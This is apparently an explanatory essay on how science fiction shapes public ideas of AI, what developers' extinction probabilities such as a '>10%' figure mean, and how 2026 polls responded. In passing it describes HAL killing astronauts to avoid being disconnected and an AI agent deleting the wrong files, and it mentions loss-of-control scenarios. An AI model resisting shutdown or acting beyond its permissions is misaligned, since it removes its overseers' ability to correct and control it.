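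All such findings are correlations. Someone who enjoys gadgets may both watch *Star Trek* and like image generators, without either causing the other. The 2024 study included an experiment, but the researchers varied which tweets about AI art people read, not which films they watched. *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) related how much news and entertainment about AI people consumed to their views of AI that could match humans across most kinds of thinking. Its topic is closer to the subject of extinction warnings, but it also measures an association.

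Frightening ideas about AI can also come from the news. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, found that some Americans described AI as a form of social progress and others as a Pandora's box of uncontrollable harm. People who followed technology news more were more likely to use each description. A researcher who measured only film viewing could therefore wrongly attribute to films ideas that people got from the news.

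Experiments on other subjects show that fiction can change attitudes. In *It’s the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), Calvert Jones and Celia Paris report three experiments on popular dystopian stories. The stories increased people's support for radical and violent political action, according to PoliSciData's *Dystopian Fiction Fans Might Actually Welcome Violence*. This is weak evidence that *The Terminator* makes people expect a machine uprising, because approving of rebellion is different from predicting one.

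A direct test would be to randomly assign people to watch *The Terminator*, *Her* or an unrelated film, then ask them some weeks later how likely they think AI is to turn against humans. Even this test would measure only the effect of one more film on people who have already seen dozens. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a review of English-language research up to 2025, concludes that the effect on the public is complex and depends heavily on context. That seems right, given how much the results differ from one technology to the next.

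### Reasoning from films when history has no examples

In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, Daniel Drezner, who writes about international relations and popular culture, explains why *The Terminator* comes up so often in discussions of AI. He starts from the availability heuristic, the habit of relying on whatever examples come to mind most easily. When people hear about an unfamiliar danger, they look for something similar that they already know. For most dangers they can find real cases, such as earlier floods or epidemics. There are very few historical cases of the world nearly ending, and fewer still in which a new technology was the cause, but fiction has many vivid ones.

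Suppose a man hears that AI could kill everyone and wonders whether it would resist being switched off. He can't remember a real case, so he thinks of HAL, the calm-voiced computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills astronauts to avoid being disconnected. He may then judge the warning by how well it matches the film, which could make it seem either vivid or fictional. Experts also draw on science fiction. Drezner notes that Ian Hogarth, an investor who warned about "God-like AI" in the *Financial Times*, referred to *Jurassic Park*.

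The argument rests partly on research suggesting that people do not process fiction and non-fiction in fundamentally different ways. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Tom Clancy novels shaped American foreign policy* (2018) describes one version of this idea, from the political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave. They propose that people build "synthetic experiences" out of stories, which then affect how they understand the world, much as real experiences do. They reject the view that audiences discard the fiction and keep the facts. If they are right, someone who has watched HAL refuse to open the doors has something like a memory of a disobedient computer.

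Drezner also cites Carpenter and Young to support the claim that fictional references prime an audience to see events in a particular way, but their experiment supports this only for keen science fiction viewers. His argument explains where people get their comparisons more persuasively than it explains what they end up believing, because someone can think of HAL first and then decide that HAL is a poor guide to AI.

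If Drezner is right, people should rely on films less as real examples accumulate. Someone who has seen an AI agent delete the wrong files can reason from a real case, though one far less serious than Skynet. Nobody will ever be able to look back on human extinction, so fiction may influence how people think about that risk the longest.

### People know that it's only a film

Most adults who have seen *The Terminator* would deny that it is a forecast. In research on biotechnology in the UK, Kitzinger found that most people did not treat science fiction films as a simple indication of what would really happen. In focus groups about new technologies, Hughes and Kitzinger found that people used fiction mainly as a metaphor or an illustration. On this view, "it's like Skynet" is short for "it's a machine that we can't control", and someone who had never seen the film would have the same worry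 but need more words to express it.

Vicsek and Pinter review this work in *Envisioning AI futures* (2026) and think that fiction can affect people without persuading them. They interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25, and left out anyone who studied a technical subject or worked in IT. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student really expected.

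The students easily described bad futures. Many thought first of *The Terminator*, and others mentioned *The Matrix* or the television series *Black Mirror*. About a third at some point only named a film and assumed the interviewer would understand. One answered, "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good futures, such as better healthcare or less dangerous work, were short and vague, and few films came to mind that could add detail. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap".

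The students did not usually treat the films as predictions, but they thought milder versions of the same problems might be real. The films therefore influenced which problems they considered, as well as the words they used. A student might reject the idea of a robot dictatorship and instead expect machines to make too many of our decisions, without ever asking whether AI might do harm in a way no film has shown.

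Only 15 of the 60 students said they liked science fiction. Vicsek and Pinter point out that its images also reach people through memes, stock photos and conversation. This is a problem for any study that compares viewers with non-viewers, because the non-viewers have absorbed some of the same ideas.

The interviews have weaknesses too. The interviewers asked about robots as well as AI, which probably brought robot films to mind. Bad futures may also be easier to describe whatever science fiction people have seen or read, because a disaster makes a better story than shorter hospital queues. The students' accounts can't show whether they would have imagined brighter futures if they had grown up with different films.

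### Friendlier machines in Japan

Most of this evidence comes from the United States and the United Kingdom. Cave and Dihal drew the hopes and fears they describe from English-language Western stories, and *Scary Robots* warns against applying its British results to the rest of the world. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons* notes that existing experiments on attitudes to autonomous weapons also focus almost entirely on Americans. The Hungarian interviews add another country, but the students mostly talked about Hollywood films. Harit and Tewari (2026), in *Shaping Machines in Our Image*, studied film and views of AI in India, but they describe their survey of 151 students at one university as exploratory.

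Japan is the usual counterexample. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts the aggressive machines of Western stories with those of Japanese fiction, which are more often friends or tools, such as the robot cat Doraemon. *Scary Robots* reports that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive about having an AI as a friend. Friendly stories may have made people there more relaxed about AI, or writers may have written such stories for audiences who were already relaxed about it.

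Like HAL, Doraemon is a single character with a will of his own. The main difference is that Doraemon helps people, and he has a gadget for almost every problem. A child who grew up with him could come to see AI as a person who can do anything, and have no particular reason to expect it to turn against anyone.

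## What do AI developers mean when they give odds of human extinction?

People need to know what an extinction warning means before they can judge it, whether they picture AI as HAL or as Doraemon. Much of the argument in September 2026 was about a 10% figure that researchers and executives had used for several different outcomes and time periods.

### Estimates before September 2026

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of three leading AI companies signed it: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The statement gave no probability or date. Someone who thought extinction was 1% likely could sign it as readily as someone who thought it was 50%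 likely, because even a small chance of everyone dying might deserve that priority.

The odds come from individuals. In 2025 Amodei told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). That could mean extinction or a disaster that most people would survive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Amodei at 10–25%, Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, at 10–30%, and Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%. Hinton is a Nobel laureate who helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI and left Google in 2023. In a BBC interview in September 2026, he called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate (Harford, *The problem with P(doom)*, 2026).

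People in the field call these odds "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some use the term for literal extinction, while others also include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

### The posts of 8 and 9 September

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on the stage of training in which a language model learns to predict text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is over. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* also quotes his claim that executives and senior researchers sound more sensible in the press than in private.

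Coxon gave no probability. He was reporting what other people believed could happen, and "could" fits almost any probability above zero. He also denied that the warning was a marketing stunt. He left the company two months before his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026).

The number came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. Hubinger replied on X that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) and was not clearly on track to find one. Axios dates his post to the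 same night, but The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* dates it to the following day.

Hubinger moved from "we" to "I" between the two sentences. In the first, he says what he and his colleagues believe is possible, and in the second he gives his own odds. A reader who misses the change could easily think that Anthropic had calculated a 10% chance of killing everyone.

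Other colleagues supported Coxon without giving odds. Samuel Marks, who leads another team at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps in the next few years, and that the more senior employees are generally more worried. He said first that he was posting in a personal capacity, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Zeteo reports that current OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff also agreed with the warning.

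On the Wednesday, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined the company's board. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Axios quotes a more conditional claim from him. If people build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and then most people, though not necessarily everyone, could die.

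### An employee, a chief executive and a company

Anthropic had not officially responded when The Next Web published its report. At the end of September, Reuters and the *Financial Times* described a leaked prospectus for the company's planned share sale. In it, Anthropic warned that its work could pose "existential risks to humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). Companies use a prospectus to tell investors what might go wrong, so the warning is closer to an official position than an employee's post is, but it isn't an endorsement of Hubinger's figure.

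| Who | Speaking as | Odds | Outcome | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, September 2026 | Former employee | None | AI "could kill us all" | End of the decade |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Employee, giving his own view | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Within ten years |
| Marks, September 2026 | Employee, in a personal capacity | None | Extinction or similarly bad | Possibly the next few years |
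| Amodei, 2025 | Chief executive | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None reported |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Company, in a leaked prospectus | None reported | "Existential risks to humanity" | None reported |

Journalists often merged the first two rows. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) attributes the 10% to the "whistleblower" and moves the deadline to 2030, combining Hubinger's number with Coxon's date. Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) quotes Hubinger's words correctly but then describes them as a forecast for 2030. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) has "within the next decade" in the text but "this decade" in the summary at the top. The headline of Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* presents the employees' posts as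 a threat by their employer.

Moving the deadline makes a big difference to the risk. Suppose the chance of extinction is the same every year, and call it *r*. The chance that humanity survives ten years is then (1 − *r*)¹⁰. If the ten-year risk is 10%, this must equal 0.9, so

*r* = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105,

or about 1% a year. From September 2026 to the end of 2030 is about 4.3 years, and the same yearly risk gives a total of about 4.4% over that time. A 10% risk by the end of 2030 would need about 2.4% a year, which adds up to about 22% over ten years. So the journalists who moved the deadline more than doubled the risk. Hubinger also wrote "more than 10%", which sets only a minimum.

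The constant yearly risk is a convenient assumption that Hubinger probably doesn't share. According to Axios, experts generally agree that ChatGPT and its current rivals are not plotting to end the world. People who worry about extinction mostly worry about much more capable systems, so they would put little of the risk in the first months and more of it after someone builds such a system. One person might think there is a 50% chance that someone builds it within ten years and a 20% chance that everyone dies if they do, which gives 10% overall. Another could reach the same 10% from a 20% chance of building it and a 50% chance that everyone dies. They would disagree about how soon to worry and how dangerous the system would be. A user who wonders whether the chatbot on her phone might kill her is thinking of a different system from the one in these estimates.

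### A degree of belief

Hubinger's figure is a subjective probability, or degree of belief, which expresses how strongly he expects something to happen. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance finds it as plausible as drawing a red ball, without looking, from an urn in which ten of the hundred balls are red. An insurer can base a driver's 5% risk of a crash on the crashes of similar drivers, but there are no past human extinctions to count. An extinction estimate is still meaningful without such a record, but it may not be accurate.

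We can sometimes check whether a person's degrees of belief are any good. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on many days and it rains on about one in ten of them, her 10% deserves some trust. Harford describes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's rules for testing experts this way, which are to define the event precisely, set a deadline and wait. This doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to check the estimate if it happened. If people are still here in 2036, Hubinger's estimate might have been reasonable or absurd, since even a 10% risk usually doesn't happen.

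Forecasters can still be tested on smaller disasters. Tetlock is part of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems forecast harms ranging from a thousand deaths to the death of a tenth of the world's population. The smaller harms happen often enough to check the forecasts, and may be informative about the larger ones. Harford reports that the project puts the chance of AI killing about a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. But a forecaster who is good at predicting smaller disasters could still be bad at predicting one unlike any so far.

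Developers and the public often understand the same number differently. *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* (Valentine, 2026) explains that among people who discuss AI risk, a 20% chance of extinction means something like "unlikely but far from impossible". Most other people see probabilities in rain forecasts, polls and the odds of surviving surgery, which usually come from a known procedure. When an expert gives a number in her own field, they assume she has calculated it. Valentine compares this to a financial adviser who tells a client that his savings have a 0.05% chance of being wiped out, and later admits that she guessed. The client would be angry even if the guess had been sincere.

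Axios quotes Hinton telling CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" based on a gut feeling. A guess from someone who has spent decades on neural networks may still be worth more than a guess from someone who hasn't. But the odds also depend on how governments, armies and companies would react, and a computer scientist has no special expertise in that.

### What changes the answer

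The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Its report *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their median answers for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

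| Median expert's odds that AI kills more than 10% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The same panel's answer varies from 0.08% to 10% depending on the deadline and the pace of progress. The 10% in the last column is a far milder forecast than Hubinger's similar figure, because it covers more than seventy years instead of ten, assumes rapid progress, and includes disasters that nine in ten people survive.

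The odds depend on the outcome being estimated as much as on the deadline. The Irish Times describes an earlier study in which forecasters with unusually good records estimated a 2.1% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by the end of the century, but only a 0.38% chance that it would cause extinction. Killing everyone is much harder than killing a tenth, because it means reaching people on remote islands and in submarines. Some people who warn of extinction do mean the death of every human. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes him telling CNN that he means "the last human drawing the last breath".

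Estimates also depend on what people expect governments to do. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought that smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before any disaster killed a tenth of humanity. A comment on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* argues that some low estimates probably assume governments will ban or restrict the technology, so it would be a mistake to cite them as a reason not to regulate. If a man thinks his house is unlikely to burn down because it has smoke alarms, his low estimate isn't a reason to remove them. Hubinger's post doesn't specify whether his figure assumes new laws, a pause in development or business as usual.

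### How much do experts disagree?

The largest surveys on extinction come from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 responses remained after AI Impacts removed those from people it had invited by mistake.

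The main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. The mean was higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Hanania reports that a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more. In the previous round, in 2023, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%.

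So Hubinger's figure isn't an outlier, but the survey doesn't confirm it. The question had no deadline and included outcomes in which people survive but lose control over their future. Researchers who worry about AI may also have been more willing to answer, and researchers at the leading companies were probably under-represented because these companies now publish less.

Researchers' answers also depend on how the question is worded. In the 2022 survey, according to Nolan, the typical researcher gave 5% for AI advances causing extinction or something similar, but 10% when the question specified that humans had lost control of advanced AI. No consistent person could give both answers, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Mentioning a specific way may have made the outcome easier to imagine, and so seem more likely. This would fit Drezner's argument about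 *The Terminator*, that people judge unfamiliar risks by how readily an example comes to mind.

Surveys of people with a special interest in the subject give much higher numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard University gave an average estimate of 50.5% before the event. The organisers had adapted the AI Impacts question, adding the word "unimpeded", which invited people to imagine AI development without restrictions. The non-profit Palisade Research interviewed current and former employees of leading AI companies, including Geoffrey Irving, who put the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who put it at 10% or more and called that absurdly high. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they aren't representative, according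 to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

At the extremes, *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the computer scientist Yann LeCun at below 0.01% and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses, not facts, and has written that they are "all over the place because we are clueless". If the people giving these odds are all answering the same question, most of them must be badly wrong, but some are probably answering a different one.

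### Forecasts or prophecies?

Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at RAND, an American research organisation, thinks these numbers are "better understood as prophecies" than as quantitative forecasts by qualified experts, which is how people present them. The Los Angeles Times quotes him as saying that every one of them involves "critical untestable assumptions about how events will unfold". Someone who puts the odds of extinction at 10% needs a view on how capable AI will become, what it will do, whether people will notice in time, and whether anyone will survive, and nobody can test that sequence of events in a laboratory.

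Vermeer and his colleagues also studied how human extinction might be carried out using nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. They concluded in 2025 that anyone trying to kill all of humanity by these means would face major obstacles, but they could not rule extinction out. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Vermeer, 2025), he argues that killing everyone would be harder than many people believe.

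In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why nobody can check the numbers. They describe two ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. One is to count similar past events, as insurers do, but nothing in history is similar enough to extinction by AI. The other is to calculate from a reliable theory, as astronomers can partly do for asteroid impacts, but no such theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which they accept private companies may find useful. But they object to governments restricting people's freedom on the basis of a number that nobody can justify to the people affected.

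These are good reasons not to treat 10% as a measurement. They are weaker reasons to think the true risk is small, because a person who says 0.01% also relies on untestable assumptions, such as that the obstacles Vermeer found would stop a system far more capable than any human. "Prophecy" is also slightly misleading, since a prophet usually announces what will happen, while someone who says "more than 10%" may well expect humanity to survive. Researchers can test parts of the argument, such as whether AI agents obey restrictions or hide what they are doing, even if they can't measure the probability of extinction.

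### Acting without a reliable number

Irving, who gave even odds, wrote in September that "we will have to act despite uncertainty". A government's choice to wait for a better estimate is sensible only if the risk is low enough or likely to stay low until better evidence arrives. A minister who refuses to give a number still has a rough belief about the risk, and stating it lets other people challenge it. A reader of AI Snake Oil, the blog where Narayanan and Kapoor first published their essay, argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI would make things worse. He still accepted the essay's advice that governments should choose policies that suit a range of estimates.

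Suppose a safety rule would cut the risk of extinction by a fifth. If the risk is 10%, the rule removes 2 percentage points. If the risk is 0.4%, it removes 0.08. A minister who would accept the rule for a reduction of 0.05 points should adopt it on either estimate, without knowing which is right. If she would accept it only for a reduction of a full point, she has to decide between the estimates, and the objections of Vermeer, Narayanan and Kapoor matter to her decision. She also has to guess how well the rule would work, which may be just as hard as estimating the risk.

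This reply justifies stating a belief, but not as a bare percentage. Hubinger could have conveyed more by adding what he assumed about new laws, how unsure he was, and that he had reached the figure by judgement. This would have made his post longer, duller, and harder for journalists to attribute to Anthropic.

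## How did the public respond to the developers' odds?

Most people who saw Hubinger's 10% in September 2026 probably saw it in a short post or headline that didn't explain the assumptions behind it. Axios reported that Coxon's resignation post, which Hubinger was answering, had more than 110 million views on X within days. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* later gave Bloomberg's figure of more than 150 million. A view means only that the post appeared on a screen, and one person can account for several. The count therefore shows that the post spread widely, but it is weak evidence of how many people believed it.

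### What was new about the warning?

Little in the argument was new. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's post with earlier ones by researchers who resigned over safety. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", and his post got 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, he warned that "the world is in peril", and his post got about 1 million views in two days. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

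The resignation shocked Newport less than the replies from people who still worked at Anthropic, because former employees had made such claims before. Hubinger's reply also included a number, which is easier to put in a headline than the word "peril".

The audience had also changed since Hinton left Google in May 2023, when ChatGPT was five months old and few people had an opinion about data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI runs on. Lichtenberg reports that American opinion on data centres shifted from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September, 77% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity prices. Gallup (2026) reports that Americans' attitudes towards AI in the Bentley-Gallup survey worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, most of all among young adults. In an essay on Interconnects, the AI researcher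 Nathan Lambert describes Coxon as stumbling into a "powder keg" that he didn't know was there.

The public mood can't be the whole explanation, though. Sharma's warning was about as frightening as Coxon's and came just as opinion was turning, but it got roughly a hundredth of the views. Public opinion did not change enough in the seven months between the two warnings to account for that difference.

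Lichtenberg's other explanation better fits such a large difference. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call it an "availability cascade" when people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it, which makes it seem more plausible still. In a related process, people copy each other's judgements. Once a thousand people have endorsed a claim, the next person may reasonably trust them over her own weak evidence, but her endorsement then adds to the crowd without adding information. Small early accidents, such as which popular account shares a post first, can decide whether either process occurs. As Lichtenberg points out, a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's huge audience isn't evidence that he was more or less right than Sharma.

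### Why would anyone build it?

Many readers of the posts had the same question, which Axios worded as "Why are we racing toward a technology its own builders believe could destroy us?" Axios compared Hubinger to a head of safety at Boeing who tells passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing doesn't yet know how to make it safe. Nobody would expect Boeing to go on building the aircraft after such a warning.

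Marks gave the industry's usual answer, which is that companies carry on because of commercial pressure and because they fear that "less responsible" competitors would otherwise get there first (Fortune, 2026). An example with made-up numbers shows how this could be sincere. Suppose the staff of a careful company think the risk of extinction is 12% if careless rivals build superintelligence without them, and 10% if they take part and make it somewhat safer. They would then believe that their work reduces the risk. If every company stopped, the risk might fall to 1%, but no company can achieve that by stopping alone. The staff would therefore keep building and also ask for everybody to slow down together. Amodei, Altman and Musk all called for slower development that month, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

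The 10% figure is the argument's weak point, because taking part could raise the risk to 14% if another competitor makes everyone hurry. People whose salaries depend on taking part are badly placed to judge that risk. Coxon told Axios that there was "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead.

People outside the industry often found the developers' answer too convenient. *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* includes an argument that if the companies truly fear extinction, they should stop and use all their resources to make other companies stop, and that anything else would be monstrous. If they don't fear it, the argument goes, they must be talking about it for some other reason, such as an approaching share sale or the wish to recruit engineers who take such fears seriously. The reasoning about rivals is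 a fair reply to the demand that a company stop alone, but it doesn't answer the demand that the company lobby as hard as it can for a rule that would stop everyone.

### Washington and the Pentagon

Politicians reacted within about two days, and concern crossed party lines. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative, pointed to the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would set up oversight of advanced models. Lichtenberg reports that a former Treasury minister in Britain called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that the following week Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, headlined the same event on controlling AI.

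Emil Michael, the chief technology officer of the US Defense Department, rejected the warning at a defence conference that Thursday. According to The Next Web, he said it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop" and that Coxon had put all the existing fears into one well-written tweet. He thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and contact with government could deal with the dangers. He was not a neutral judge of Anthropic, because his department was in court with the company over limits on military use of its models. He told reporters the same day that the department had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work elsewhere.

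Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and long-standing critic of the industry, objected more specifically that he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI killed all humans, though he took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously. President Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax". But later in September he met technology leaders at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

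### What the polls asked

Several polling organisations surveyed Americans in the weeks after the posts. The London firm Public First polled 2,064 adults online for Politico on 13–15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The Express Tribune reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. Most headlines gave the total, 63%. Common Dreams quotes Politico's summary that 63% "say AI could destroy humanity one day".

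Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In October, a poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post* asked people to rate the size of various AI risks, including extinction. The table also includes two polls from before Coxon's post. One is by Yahoo and YouGov, and Jain (2026) describes the other in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, written for the magazine The Argument.

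| Poll | When | Who answered | What they thought | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | US adults | Likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
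| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026 | US adults | Very or somewhat concerned about human survival | 73% |
| ABC/*Washington Post*/Ipsos | October 2026 | US adults | High risk of human extinction | 33% |

Fear of extinction almost certainly did not halve in the first half of 2026, more than double in September or collapse in October, although the poll results followed that pattern. The last three polls took place within about a month of each other, yet their results differ by as much as 40 percentage points.

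A person can answer these polls differently without changing her mind about the risk. Suppose a nurse has read about Hubinger's estimate and thinks 10% sounds about right. She is concerned about human survival, so she belongs to Quinnipiac's 73%. She would probably call a 10% chance of everyone dying at least a moderate risk, which puts her in Politico's 63%. She doesn't think extinction is likely, so she would have answered "no" to Yahoo and The Argument. Whether she calls 10% a "high risk" depends on whether she compares it with a coin toss or with the risk of flying.

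The polls' results are closer if we count only the strongest answers. In the Politico poll, 37% called destruction almost certain or the risk significant. In Quinnipiac's, 38% were very concerned, and in the ABC poll 33% saw a high risk. Part of that agreement may be luck, since the wording of the answers still differs. Together, the results suggest that about a third of Americans were seriously worried about extinction that autumn and roughly another third were uneasy about it. The statement "Nearly three-quarters fear for human survival" is also accurate, but half of those people chose the milder answer.

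Among the risks The Pulse of NH reports from the ABC poll, extinction was also the one that the fewest people rated as high. More people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%), leaving people unable to make their own decisions (62%) and increasing inequality (54%). People still seemed to worry about risks other than extinction.

Party made a smaller difference than it does on many American issues. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) shows that 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Kamala Harris voters chose "almost certain" in the Politico poll, while 17% of Trump voters and 26% of Harris voters chose "significant". The gap was wider in the October poll, in which 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. Trump's dismissal of the warnings may have widened it, but the polls also used different questions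 and grouped people differently, the Politico poll by past vote and the October poll by party.

The other large September polls did not give a percentage chance of extinction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, in which most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use AI to harm others. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, in which 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. "Serious harm" could equally mean extinction, unemployment or fraud.

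### Slower, but not stopped

People agreed more about what to do. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad. In Politico's poll, 48% preferred to pause development because AI was already "good enough", while 31% preferred to continue it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll, published on 8 October, in which 64% thought AI was developing "too fast".

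Here, too, the answers depended on the options offered. CBS found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, while Quinnipiac found that 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. These results are compatible because a temporary stop is easier to accept than a permanent one. Most people in the CBS survey also thought the US must develop AI faster than China, while 73% of those in the Reuters/Ipsos poll thought safe development mattered more than staying ahead of other countries. People can want both and still clearly prefer safety when asked to choose.

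### Did the warnings change anyone's mind?

We can't tell how much the September posts changed people's views, because none of the pollsters above asked similar people the same question about extinction in both August and October. Two of them repeated broader questions. The share of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll* gives the September margin of error as 3 points. If August's was the same, the margin for the change is about 4.2 points (the square root of 3² + 3²), so the rise could be chance. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little different from its result in March.

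Neither question mentions extinction, and a person could become more afraid of extinction without expecting more harm in daily life. But the results make a sudden general turn against AI unlikely. Much of the fear certainly predates Coxon's post. Yahoo got its 53% figure eleven months earlier. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) describes Chapman University's yearly survey of Americans' fears, which was conducted in the spring. AI harming the political process already ranked third, just behind another world war, and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh.

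The posts may have done more to get people's attention than to convince them. In The Argument's poll in early summer, 27% of voters thought extinction by AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Jain calculates that 25% of voters thought AI would probably drive humanity extinct but did not rank it among their main concerns. People often hold a belief for years without acting on it, particularly when they agree to it only because a pollster asks. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. Repeating Jain's question about top issues would show whether this attention had made AI a higher priority for voters.

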